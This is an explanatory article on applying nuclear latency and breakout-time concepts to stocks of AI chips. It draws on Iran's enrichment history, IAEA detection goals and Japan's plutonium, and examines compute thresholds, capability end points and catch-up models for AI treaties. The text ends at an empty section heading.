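# Nuclear latency and breakout time applied to stocks of AI chips

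## What nuclear latency and breakout time mean, and why they are applied to AI chips

AI breakout time is the time a state or company would need to produce an AI model at some stated dangerous level after deciding to do so. Suppose a company or state owns a large stock of the specialised chips used to train AI systems, and has so far kept a promise not to train a dangerous model with them. Its breakout time affects how much warning everyone else would get if it changed its mind.

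People who design international agreements on AI have started to estimate how long it would take a party to break its promises. A promise that would take three years to break is much more useful to the other parties than one its maker could break in three weeks. This idea comes from nuclear arms control, which uses the terms "nuclear latency" and "breakout time" for it.

### The nuclear terms

A state has nuclear latency if it has the materials, plants and skills to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but hasn't built any. A state can be latent without wanting a bomb. Civil power programmes produce engineers, reactors and sometimes fuel plants, so the number of latent states has grown as nuclear energy has spread. Some governments cultivate latency on purpose to keep the option of building weapons, which specialists call hedging. Hedging looks much like latency that arises from civil power,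 so analysts have to rely on indirect signs, such as enrichment far beyond what the country's reactors could use or purchases on the black market.

A threshold state is one whose nuclear latency is so advanced that getting a bomb is mainly a matter of deciding to build one. There is no official list, because other people decide which states count. Japan and Iran are the usual examples, for quite different reasons, and Germany, Canada and Brazil are also mentioned. Many more states have some latency than anyone would call threshold states.

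Breakout time is how long a state would take, once it decided to build a nuclear bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one. Natural uranium is nearly all U-238, which is no use for this purpose. Enrichment raises the share of the lighter U-235, usually in centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form to separate the two isotopes by their weight difference of about 1 percent. The process is slow and needs many machines, so Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call enrichment capacity the key determinant of breakout time.

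A state that has enough fissile material for a weapon still has to build a device around it, which takes longer. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, but that covered only producing the uranium.

Breakout time is also different from warning time, because other parties may not notice a breakout when it starts. The response window is the time they have to notice the breakout and act before it succeeds. If a breakout takes ten weeks and nobody notices for the first six, four weeks remain to agree on a response and carry it out.

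### What the chips do

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer passes examples, mostly text, through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the same weights to answer a user's question without changing them.

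Both jobs consist of vast numbers of multiplications and additions. AI chips, which descend from graphics processors, do many of these at once. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. That total depends on how many weights the model has, how much data it trains on, how many times it goes through that data, and which training algorithm the developer uses.

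Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure mixed stocks in H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a chip with half its speed counts as half an H100e. At peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 more than 3,000 years and a stock of 100,000 H100e a little under 12 days. Real runs would take longer because they reach only part of the chips' peak speed, and an owner may not be able to use a whole stock on one job. Still, the size of a stock gives a rough idea of how quickly its owner could complete a run.

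A civilian stock of AI chips is latent because the same chips can both run models and train them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and safety research, all of which use the same chips. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into making models stronger and 5 percent into safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. If the laboratory stops serving customers, it can use those chips for research without buying or building anything.

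Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so moving the whole 45 percent to research would speed it up by a little under 40 percent. During a pause, though, the laboratory does no capability research, and a cheat could use the entire stock of chips.

Enrichment plants have the same property, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make bomb fuel if the operator keeps enriching the uranium. So a country with many data centres used only to answer customers' questions has something like latency, whatever its government intends. A big cloud company has it too, a situation with no real nuclear parallel.

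A treaty therefore has to do more than locate the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods treats locating chips and checking that they aren't doing large-scale training as separate tasks. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development.

It is unclear how far AI chips are interchangeable. Some manufacturers now make chips mainly for running models, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), MIRI's research agenda, lists whether anyone could viably train models on them as an open question. If not, a stock made up mostly of these chips provides less latent capability to train models than its H100e total suggests.

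### From uranium to compute

Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification in 2023, but the most relevant comparison here is in an appendix to Sastry and colleagues' paper of February 2024. It compares the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into yellowcake concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into low- or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor it. Sastry and colleagues found the comparison encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades, largely by keeping careful accounts of nuclear material.

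Nuclear latency and breakout time are applied to chips rather than the other inputs to AI for practical reasons. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, large numbers of them need a large building and a lot of electricity, and a handful of companies control the supply. Some steps in chip production depend on a single company, whereas each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

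Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy between chips and uranium fails because data, not chips, is the material being processed. They suggest comparing a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This comparison is more useful for breakout estimates because the number of chips sets how fast a developer can train a model, just as the number of centrifuges sets how fast a state can enrich uranium.

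Some other differences between the nuclear and AI cases are more worrying. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border. A leaked bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, whereas a person with moderate skills who downloads a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it.

In that appendix, breakout time still refers only to uranium. Barnett and Scher applied the term to AI in May 2025, when they included "compute breakout time" in a list of about 400 research questions. They define it broadly, as the time an actor would need for particular prohibited AI activities. Their examples include how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip comparable to the H100, and how long a state would take to build a covert data centre. Later writers have mostly used a particular AI model or capability as the end point of the estimate.

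Most of the detailed work is from 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) calls such a deal a "verified slowdown". The scenario comes with a supplement on covert AI projects, but a member of the writing team later argued, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, that an open collapse of the deal is probably the bigger danger. The two cases need separate estimates, because a covert project can use only hidden chips, while a government that leaves the deal openly can use every chip it owns.

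*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a kind of treaty that others had proposed in 2025, which would cap the compute used for any one training run. It proposes that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing, based on how fast companies have built large data centres. *AI breakout time*, an essay written hurriedly before the Trump–Xi summit of late September, proposes a pause on AI modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from the material for a bomb. The pause would have a similar built-in delay. Gan finds that the response window shrinks if both sides keep installing chips during a pause, because a cheat with more chips reaches the forbidden level sooner.

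Some writers object to applying nuclear concepts to AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a commentary for the national security site War on the Rocks, says in its subtitle that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in Russian by Minval Politika, gives a fuller objection. It argues that states built nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, whereas private companies build AI and move faster than governments can regulate. It also argues that nuclear material is much easier to track and count than the components of AI.

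Much of this concerns whether the world could set up a nuclear-style inspectorate for AI. A breakout estimate needs only an amount of work and a rate at which someone can do it, so it would make sense even if AI resembled nuclear weapons in no other way. The point about counting does apply, but chips are the part of AI that people can count reasonably well. The amount of work is harder to establish.

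### The amount of work is unknown

Physicists know roughly how much weapons-grade uranium a bomb takes, and inspectors can weigh what a state has, but nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model takes.

One reason is that people haven't agreed on what "dangerous" means. Barnett and Scher also list this among their questions, and they point out that if someone could make an existing model dangerous by fine-tuning it, which takes comparatively little extra training, the relevant amount of compute would be low.

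Another difference is that the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve, while the amount of uranium in a simple bomb stays the same. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues expected progress in hardware and software to weaken controls on chips.

The September essay argues that the last stretch before the danger line could go faster than earlier ones, because a good AI model helps researchers build a better one, whereas having 25 pounds of enriched uranium doesn't help a state enrich the next 25. Gan's model includes the same effect by assuming that, for equal compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. It is easier to believe that research would speed up than that it would speed up tenfold.

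Breakout time depends heavily on how much compute the dangerous model takes. Running the 100,000 H100e at peak speed, the owner would need just under 12 days if the model takes 10^26 FLOP, nearly four months if it takes 10^27, and more than three years if it takes 10^28. An inspector who counted every chip correctly could therefore still be wrong about the breakout time by a factor of a hundred.

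To allow for this, the essay recommends that a pause aim for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one year.

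## How breakout time was estimated for Iran, and why Japan is judged differently

Analysts get a nuclear breakout time from one division. They take the enrichment work a state would still have to do to get one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, and divide it by the work its centrifuges can do in a year:

*breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each one does per year)*

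Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, the number of SWU depends on how much uranium goes through the centrifuges and how far they enrich it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. These amounts allow for losses in processing, so they are larger than the minimum needed for an explosion.

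Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, calculated Iran's breakout time for the Washington Institute in 2015. He estimated that enriching one significant quantity from natural uranium to weapons grade takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, each of which could do at most about 1 SWU a year. At about 9,000 SWU a year in total, he estimated that the work would take six to seven months.

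The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Iran had another 9,000 IR-1s that it wasn't running, and switching them on would shorten the estimate to just over three months. The machines had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU, and at the lower rate the original 9,000 would need almost nine months.

Even a modest civil enrichment plant can worry people, because a bomb takes much less enrichment work than a year of reactor fuel. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr needs about 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculated that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running would take more than ten years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, but only 6.8 months to make the material for a bomb. A plant big enough to supply the reactor could instead make enough material for about 25 bombs a year.

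### Why a part-enriched stock matters so much

Heinonen's estimate of six to seven months assumes a state starts with natural uranium. A state that already has enriched uranium has much less enrichment work left, even if the enrichment level sounds low.

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235, and enrichment removes the others. Reaching 3.67 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, means removing about 810 atoms, which leaves 7 U-235 atoms in roughly 190. About 35 atoms are left at 20 percent, 12 at 60 percent, and 8 at weapons grade. So most of the removal is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, and almost all of it by 60 percent. Counting atoms isn't quite the same as counting SWU, and real plants lose some U-235 along the way, but the overall pattern holds.

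*Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a Foreign Policy Research Institute critique of the American negotiating position, calls low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase borrowed from two physicists. About 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium is enough to make one significant quantity. A state with less has to enrich some natural uranium from the start, which adds months.

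### The one-year target

When the talks that led to the 2015 deal began, Iran's breakout time was on the order of weeks, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). By the time the parties signed, the usual estimate was two to three months, assuming Iran would run every installed centrifuge and use its stock of low-enriched uranium. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade.

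The negotiators could have reached the same breakout time by allowing a larger stock of enriched uranium and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse. They settled on 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, a stock of no more than 300 kg, and enrichment no higher than 3.67 percent.

These limits imply a breakout time of roughly a year. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges would need about twelve months to do 5,000 SWU, and at 0.75 they would need sixteen. Using the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would shorten this somewhat, but 300 kg is less than a third of what a bomb would need. The limit on the stock mattered as much as the limit on the machines, because Iran could have finished much sooner with 5,060 centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The official estimate used the IR-1s' demonstrated performance, which was well below what their designers intended. If Iran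 had run them better, breakout time would have fallen without Iran breaking any limit on numbers.

Critics disputed the number of centrifuges assumed in the estimate. Iran could keep about 14,000 more, mainly for spare parts, and the political scientist Alan Kuperman called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave them in storage during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would use them, but argued that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of centrifuges would take considerable time, and that they tend to break if the operator rushes. That seems the better argument, though it depends on an estimate of how fast Iran could install centrifuges, which is much less certain than a count of those already running.

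The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* gives the limit on centrifuges as ten years and the limit on the enriched uranium stock as fifteen. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington group that follows Iran's programme, Iran planned to add more advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13 and apparently faced no restriction on two of the advanced types after that. The deal took effect in January 2016, so the breakout time would have started to fall this year even if everyone had complied.

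### From a year to about a week

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran kept its commitments for another year. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran dropped them step by step from 8 May 2019 and stopped keeping them altogether on 23 February 2021.

Breakout time fell gradually at first. When Iran announced in July 2019 that it would enrich beyond 3.67 percent, Heinonen said in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months* that the early breaches would shorten breakout time by about two months. Iran also resumed using more advanced centrifuges, the IR-2m and IR-4. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates them at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so each one replaces several IR-1s. In November 2024, Iran responded to an IAEA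 resolution against it by saying it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025, more than thirty times the old cap, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. Iran had also installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. The Pentagon had already estimated a breakout time of 12 days in early 2023. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, which assumes working plants, estimated that Iran could produce enough material for five weapons in about a week and for eight in under two weeks.

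Centrifuges explain only part of the drop in Iran's breakout time. Going from a year for one bomb to a week for five is a speed-up of about 260 times per bomb. If all 20,000 machines had done 5 SWU a year, the top rating for the IR-2m and IR-4, Iran's capacity would have been about 20 times what the deal allowed. The remaining factor of about 13 has to come from the uranium, which was already enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

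Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks destroyed or disabled every centrifuge at the three main plants, nearly 22,000 in all, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). If that is correct, the breakout time at those plants, which had been about a week, could no longer be calculated because they had no working centrifuges.

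Iran hasn't let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said the agency could give no information on the size, make-up or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, or on how many centrifuges Iran now has. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still couldn't locate the 440.9 kg, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of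 nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Nobody can now work out Iran's breakout time from the IAEA's figures, because the calculation requires the size of Iran's uranium stock and its enrichment capacity, and the agency can verify neither. If Iran has no working centrifuges, its breakout time is however long it takes to build some. If it has kept the 60 percent enriched uranium and has a small enrichment plant, the time could be short. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reported in June that the missing uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That is consistent with the IAEA's measure of a significant quantity, since 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 percent enrichment contains up to 265 kg of U-235, or ten and a half significant quantities.

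### How often inspectors have to look

A breakout time is only useful to other parties if they find out in time. The IAEA deals with this by estimating how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon, which it calls conversion time, and checking the material about that often. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives the conversion times together with the goals for detection:

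| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same as pure compounds, or unused fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA deliberately uses pessimistic conversion times. It assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes and has finished the other parts of the weapon. It doesn't count the time needed to move the material or assemble the device. The 2022 edition keeps the same times and explains that the agency's standard inspection rules assume any state might be able to convert material.

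The IAEA's detection goals allow more time than conversion takes. A state with plutonium metal could in principle finish converting it in ten days, two weeks before inspectors arrived. The IAEA says only that the goals should roughly match the conversion times, and monthly visits were presumably about as much as it could manage. Inspectors could also miss a diversion when they visited, since the IAEA planned its checks of the accounts to have either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of catching one, depending on the case.

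The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and inspectors should check such material every month. This includes Iran's 60 percent uranium, although analysts estimating breakout time treat it as material that still needs enriching. The agency was already calling its check on this uranium overdue by early September 2025, and it has now been waiting 17 months.

### Japan

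On a technical estimate alone, Japan looks at least as alarming as Iran ever did. It owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tonnes was in Japan, and the other 34.5 was in Britain and France, which had separated it under contract. The plutonium in Japan comes to more than 1,200 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

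Plutonium forms in fuel while a reactor runs, and reprocessing separates it chemically from the used fuel. A state that has already separated plutonium needs no centrifuges. Much of Japan's plutonium is in mixed-oxide powder, a blend of plutonium and uranium used to make reactor fuel, and some is in finished fuel. The IAEA's conversion time for both is one to three weeks.

Japan has a civil reason for reprocessing spent fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission cites the country's limited energy resources and the smaller volume of waste that reprocessing leaves. The plan to burn the separated plutonium in reactors has gone slowly. Japan's reactors used none of it in 2025, and the big reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is still unfinished. Since 2018 the government's policy has been to shrink the stock. NEI Magazine's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025) notes that this depends on the plants at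 Rokkasho, and that the stock has worried people in Japan and abroad.

Even so, other governments are much less worried about Japan than about Iran, partly because of the inspections. The IAEA has full access under its strongest agreement, and in June 2026 it again found that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity. The accounts go down to fractions of a kilogram. In 2025 the measured stock at Japan's reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg less than the recorded stock. That is under half a significant quantity, and the Cabinet Office says measurement error or plutonium sticking to equipment can cause such gaps. The IAEA's inspection rules let it accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. However, Matsukubo criticizes the accounts in *Reference Material*, written for the Citizens'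 Nuclear Information Center, because the government has published less detail about individual plants since 2022.

The rest of the difference is political. The United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so Japan has less need of its own. Building a bomb would put that promise at risk, along with the foreign uranium that fuels Japan's reactors. Iran has no such protector. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. Iran is also the only state without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have made highly enriched uranium.

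None of this lengthens Japan's breakout time. If a future government decided to build nuclear weapons, the plutonium would still be there, and other countries would have weeks rather than months to respond. They are calm because they think such a decision is unlikely and that inspectors would notice it quickly. Both beliefs are reasonable, but breakout estimates don't account for them.

### What critics say about the measure

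Critics complain that breakout time ignores intent, and Japan is the clearest example. The omission is partly deliberate. When the IAEA works out how a state could get material for a bomb, it doesn't judge whether the state wants one. Intentions are harder to observe than centrifuges and can change quickly. Politicians make a mistake when they treat a short breakout time as evidence of a plan. It is better to use breakout time to estimate how much warning there would be if a plan existed, and to judge separately how likely a plan is.

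Breakout time also leaves out the time needed to build the weapon. Iran Watch says that Iran could make the other parts while enriching the uranium, on a laboratory scale that would be hard to detect, which is a good reason to count only the time needed to produce the weapons-grade uranium. But "12 days" can then be mistaken for the time to a bomb, which is longer by an amount that outsiders can't measure well.

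The objection about secret sites is harder to answer, because analysts base the calculation on the material and machines they know of. Defense One replies that a state using only secret sites would take much longer, which is true if it has to start with few machines and little uranium. This reply was strongest while inspectors were also watching the workshops that made centrifuge parts, since a hidden plant needs a supply of centrifuges. Iran ended that access in 2021 and removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made in between.

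Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started, and they have still not seen it. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). So the breakout calculation can leave out declared sites too.

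Finally, giving breakout time as a single number leaves out the range of plausible values. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* warns that estimates often describe the worst case and vary a lot with assumptions that the public data don't settle. The Jerusalem Post's *The bomb continues ticking* defends the calculation as accurate to within a few weeks. That defence worked when the estimate was a year, but it fails at 12 days because the error is then larger than the estimate.

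### What an AI estimate has to copy

Estimating how soon a holder of AI chips could train a dangerous model requires the same inputs. The stock of machines is the number of chips, in H100e. The argument over Iran's stored centrifuges also applies to chips in a warehouse, which should count, but only from the date when the owner could have them running. The rate is the useful work each chip does, which should be based on real training runs, as the IR-1 estimates were based on real output.

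The end point is harder to define for compute, which has no equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg. An estimator has to name a model or capability, say how much compute it takes, and show how the estimate changes if that amount is wrong.

Breakout time depends partly on what the holder already has. For Iran, the partly enriched uranium mattered about as much as the extra centrifuges, and counting only the centrifuges would have overestimated the time left by a factor of ten or more. For AI, the equivalent is an existing model that the holder could train further.

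Detection time has to be estimated separately from breakout time, because it determines how much of the breakout time is left for a response. The IAEA chose its monthly, quarterly and yearly detection goals to fit conversion times. If 100,000 H100e could produce a dangerous model in 12 days, monthly inspections of the data centre would be too slow, since its owner could start the day after one visit and finish more than two weeks before the next.

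## Deciding what counts as a breakout in AI

The choice of end point can move an AI breakout estimate from hours to years for the same owner and the same chips.

An estimate of breakout time in AI has to end at an event that someone could observe before superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, describes a breakout as a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. It uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, and once such a model existed, a response would probably come too late. The main candidates for an earlier end point are a training run above a certain size, a model that passes a test for some dangerous capability, and a developer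 overtaking the leader.

### A training run above a set size

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited to 10^23 FLOP per run, because many of these models are already public and a ban on using them would be unworkable.

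These limits are low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limits there because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high would do far more harm than guessing too low. They also wanted to allow for better algorithms, which will make a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model by the time a treaty starts than it does today.

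The limits are also consistent with the draft's allowance for unmonitored chips, which would let an owner keep up to 16 H100e outside declared sites. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

However, FLOP is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Finke points out that a cap on training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, a hundred times the limit. Developers could train that model within the limit after a little over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or after less than fourteen months if it fell sixtyfold a year.

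Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. Some recent models also do better when they run for longer on a problem, which adds capability without adding training FLOP.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They call compute "an available proxy" because a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance and an inspector can check the estimate. To slow the erosion, they would also ban research into more capable AI methods and let the treaty's technical body change the limits. This is a good answer for a treaty, which has to stop a run before it produces anything.

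The treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP is less useful to estimators than to inspectors. At peak speed, 100,000 H100e would pass it in under three hours, but the resulting model would have used about a fifth of the compute that went into gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Inspectors can use the time to reach the limit to work out how quickly a site could break the treaty, and hence how quickly an alarm has to work. To estimate the time to a dangerous model, an estimator needs a larger FLOP figure, justified by what a model of that size could do.

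### A tested capability

The alternative is to define breakout as reaching a specific capability. The usual candidates are helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and automating AI research. This kind of end point stays usable as algorithms improve, because the estimator can lower the number of FLOP needed to reach it without changing the end point itself.

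Unlike the other two, automating AI research does no direct harm. People worry about it because a model that can do the research might produce a far more capable successor before anyone could react. Barnett therefore counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help someone build a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. This definition is sensible for a cautious government but hard to apply, because almost any strong model could become dangerous with enough modification, and the definition doesn't specify how much modification to consider.

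The September proposal for a pause modelled on the Iran deal starts by defining dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help, or that enables attacks with biological weapons. It would then permit only models from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need some minimum period to reach dangerous AI. The proposal's reasoning is that a model 80 percent of the way to danger might be harmless in itself, but leave a cheater so little work that nobody would catch them in time.

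Breakout time is the time needed to go from the permitted level to the dangerous level. A treaty that permitted everything short of the dangerous level would therefore leave almost no breakout time.

The permitted level also depends on how many chips people have. A pause with a stronger permitted model and a limit of N chips per owner might have about the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and a limit of 2N, much as Iran's negotiators could trade limits on centrifuges against limits on uranium. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the authority in charge would have to lower the permitted level, perhaps by ordering owners to destroy their best models.

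Nobody can measure how close a model is to being dangerous. The permitted level is supposed to guarantee a certain breakout time, so a government would have to estimate that time before it could set the level. The proposal asks for a generous interval, which seems right, but someone would still have to say how much compute separates the permitted level from the dangerous one.

Tests of finished models are uncertain too. Barnett argues that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often miss important capabilities, and that their scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Testers may also learn the answer late. In August 2026 OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released, that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on its own scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real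 systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Deciding whether a model does this in "many" systems takes judgement as well as testing. OpenAI had built Astra and had full access to it, but for several weeks it didn't know whether the model had passed the end point, and outsiders trying to judge a hidden model would know much less.

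### When a developer is already there

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classified Astra at the Critical level, the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

If the end point is a model at OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI's breakout time is therefore zero, because the company wouldn't need to train anything to have the capability. OpenAI hasn't broken any promise by reaching that level, and safeguards may keep customers from using the capability. This end point is useful for estimating how long everyone else would take. Estimating OpenAI's breakout time requires a more advanced end point, such as a model that can run AI research unaided.

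A developer can't easily go back below the line. Inspectors can weigh uranium as it leaves a country, but Barnett argues that verifying the deletion of a model is an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and the weights of the largest public models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Running a model can also take just a few chips, even if training it took 10,000 or 100,000. The September proposal would have companies destroy the weights of GPT-6 and of its closest rivals from Anthropic. The companies might well comply, but other parties couldn't confirm it, so a careful estimator would have to keep counting them as past the line.

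### Overtaking the leader

Governments may care less about any particular capability than about a rival getting ahead. For them, breakout ends when a follower passes the leading developer. This definition doesn't require knowing what level of capability is dangerous, and people can compare the two sides' published models to judge the gap. The risk of being overtaken also affects whether a state would sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

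A follower six months behind won't necessarily take six months to catch up. Gan distinguishes the gap in capability, the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time if the leader stops. A follower makes progress partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and the second source dries up as the gap closes. If both sources keep a constant strength, the catch-up time is:

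*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d*

Here *d* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from learning to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. With *d* at about 13 percent and *u* at 3.9, a follower that is six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, compared with six months if it learns nothing from the leader.

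A follower with more compute catches up with the leader sooner. In Gan's fuller model, in which research speeds up as chips accumulate and models improve, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. If both sides pause and keep installing chips, the original follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't measurements. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and fitted the model to it.

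A follower can also overtake the leader and still lose the race. In Gan's example, the follower starts cheating on the first day of a three-year pause, while the leader waits the whole time. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build an AI better than the best human scientists, in month 39.6. In that case, overtaking is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or bargain.

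The measure doesn't work for two equal rivals, because either would be ahead as soon as it cheated. For that case, Gan counts the time a cheat would need to gain a lead of a stated size. If a decisive lead is a year of full-speed progress, a cheat needs 12 months to gain it at the start of a pause and under four months two years into it. Someone still has to judge how big a lead is decisive, which the relative end point seemed to avoid.

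An estimate of the time needed to overtake the leader is useful to two rivals deciding whether to trust each other. Other countries worried about biological weapons may not care who is ahead, so the estimate is much less useful to them. If the leader's model is already dangerous, a second developer that reaches the same level adds to the danger without overtaking the leader.

### When the clock starts

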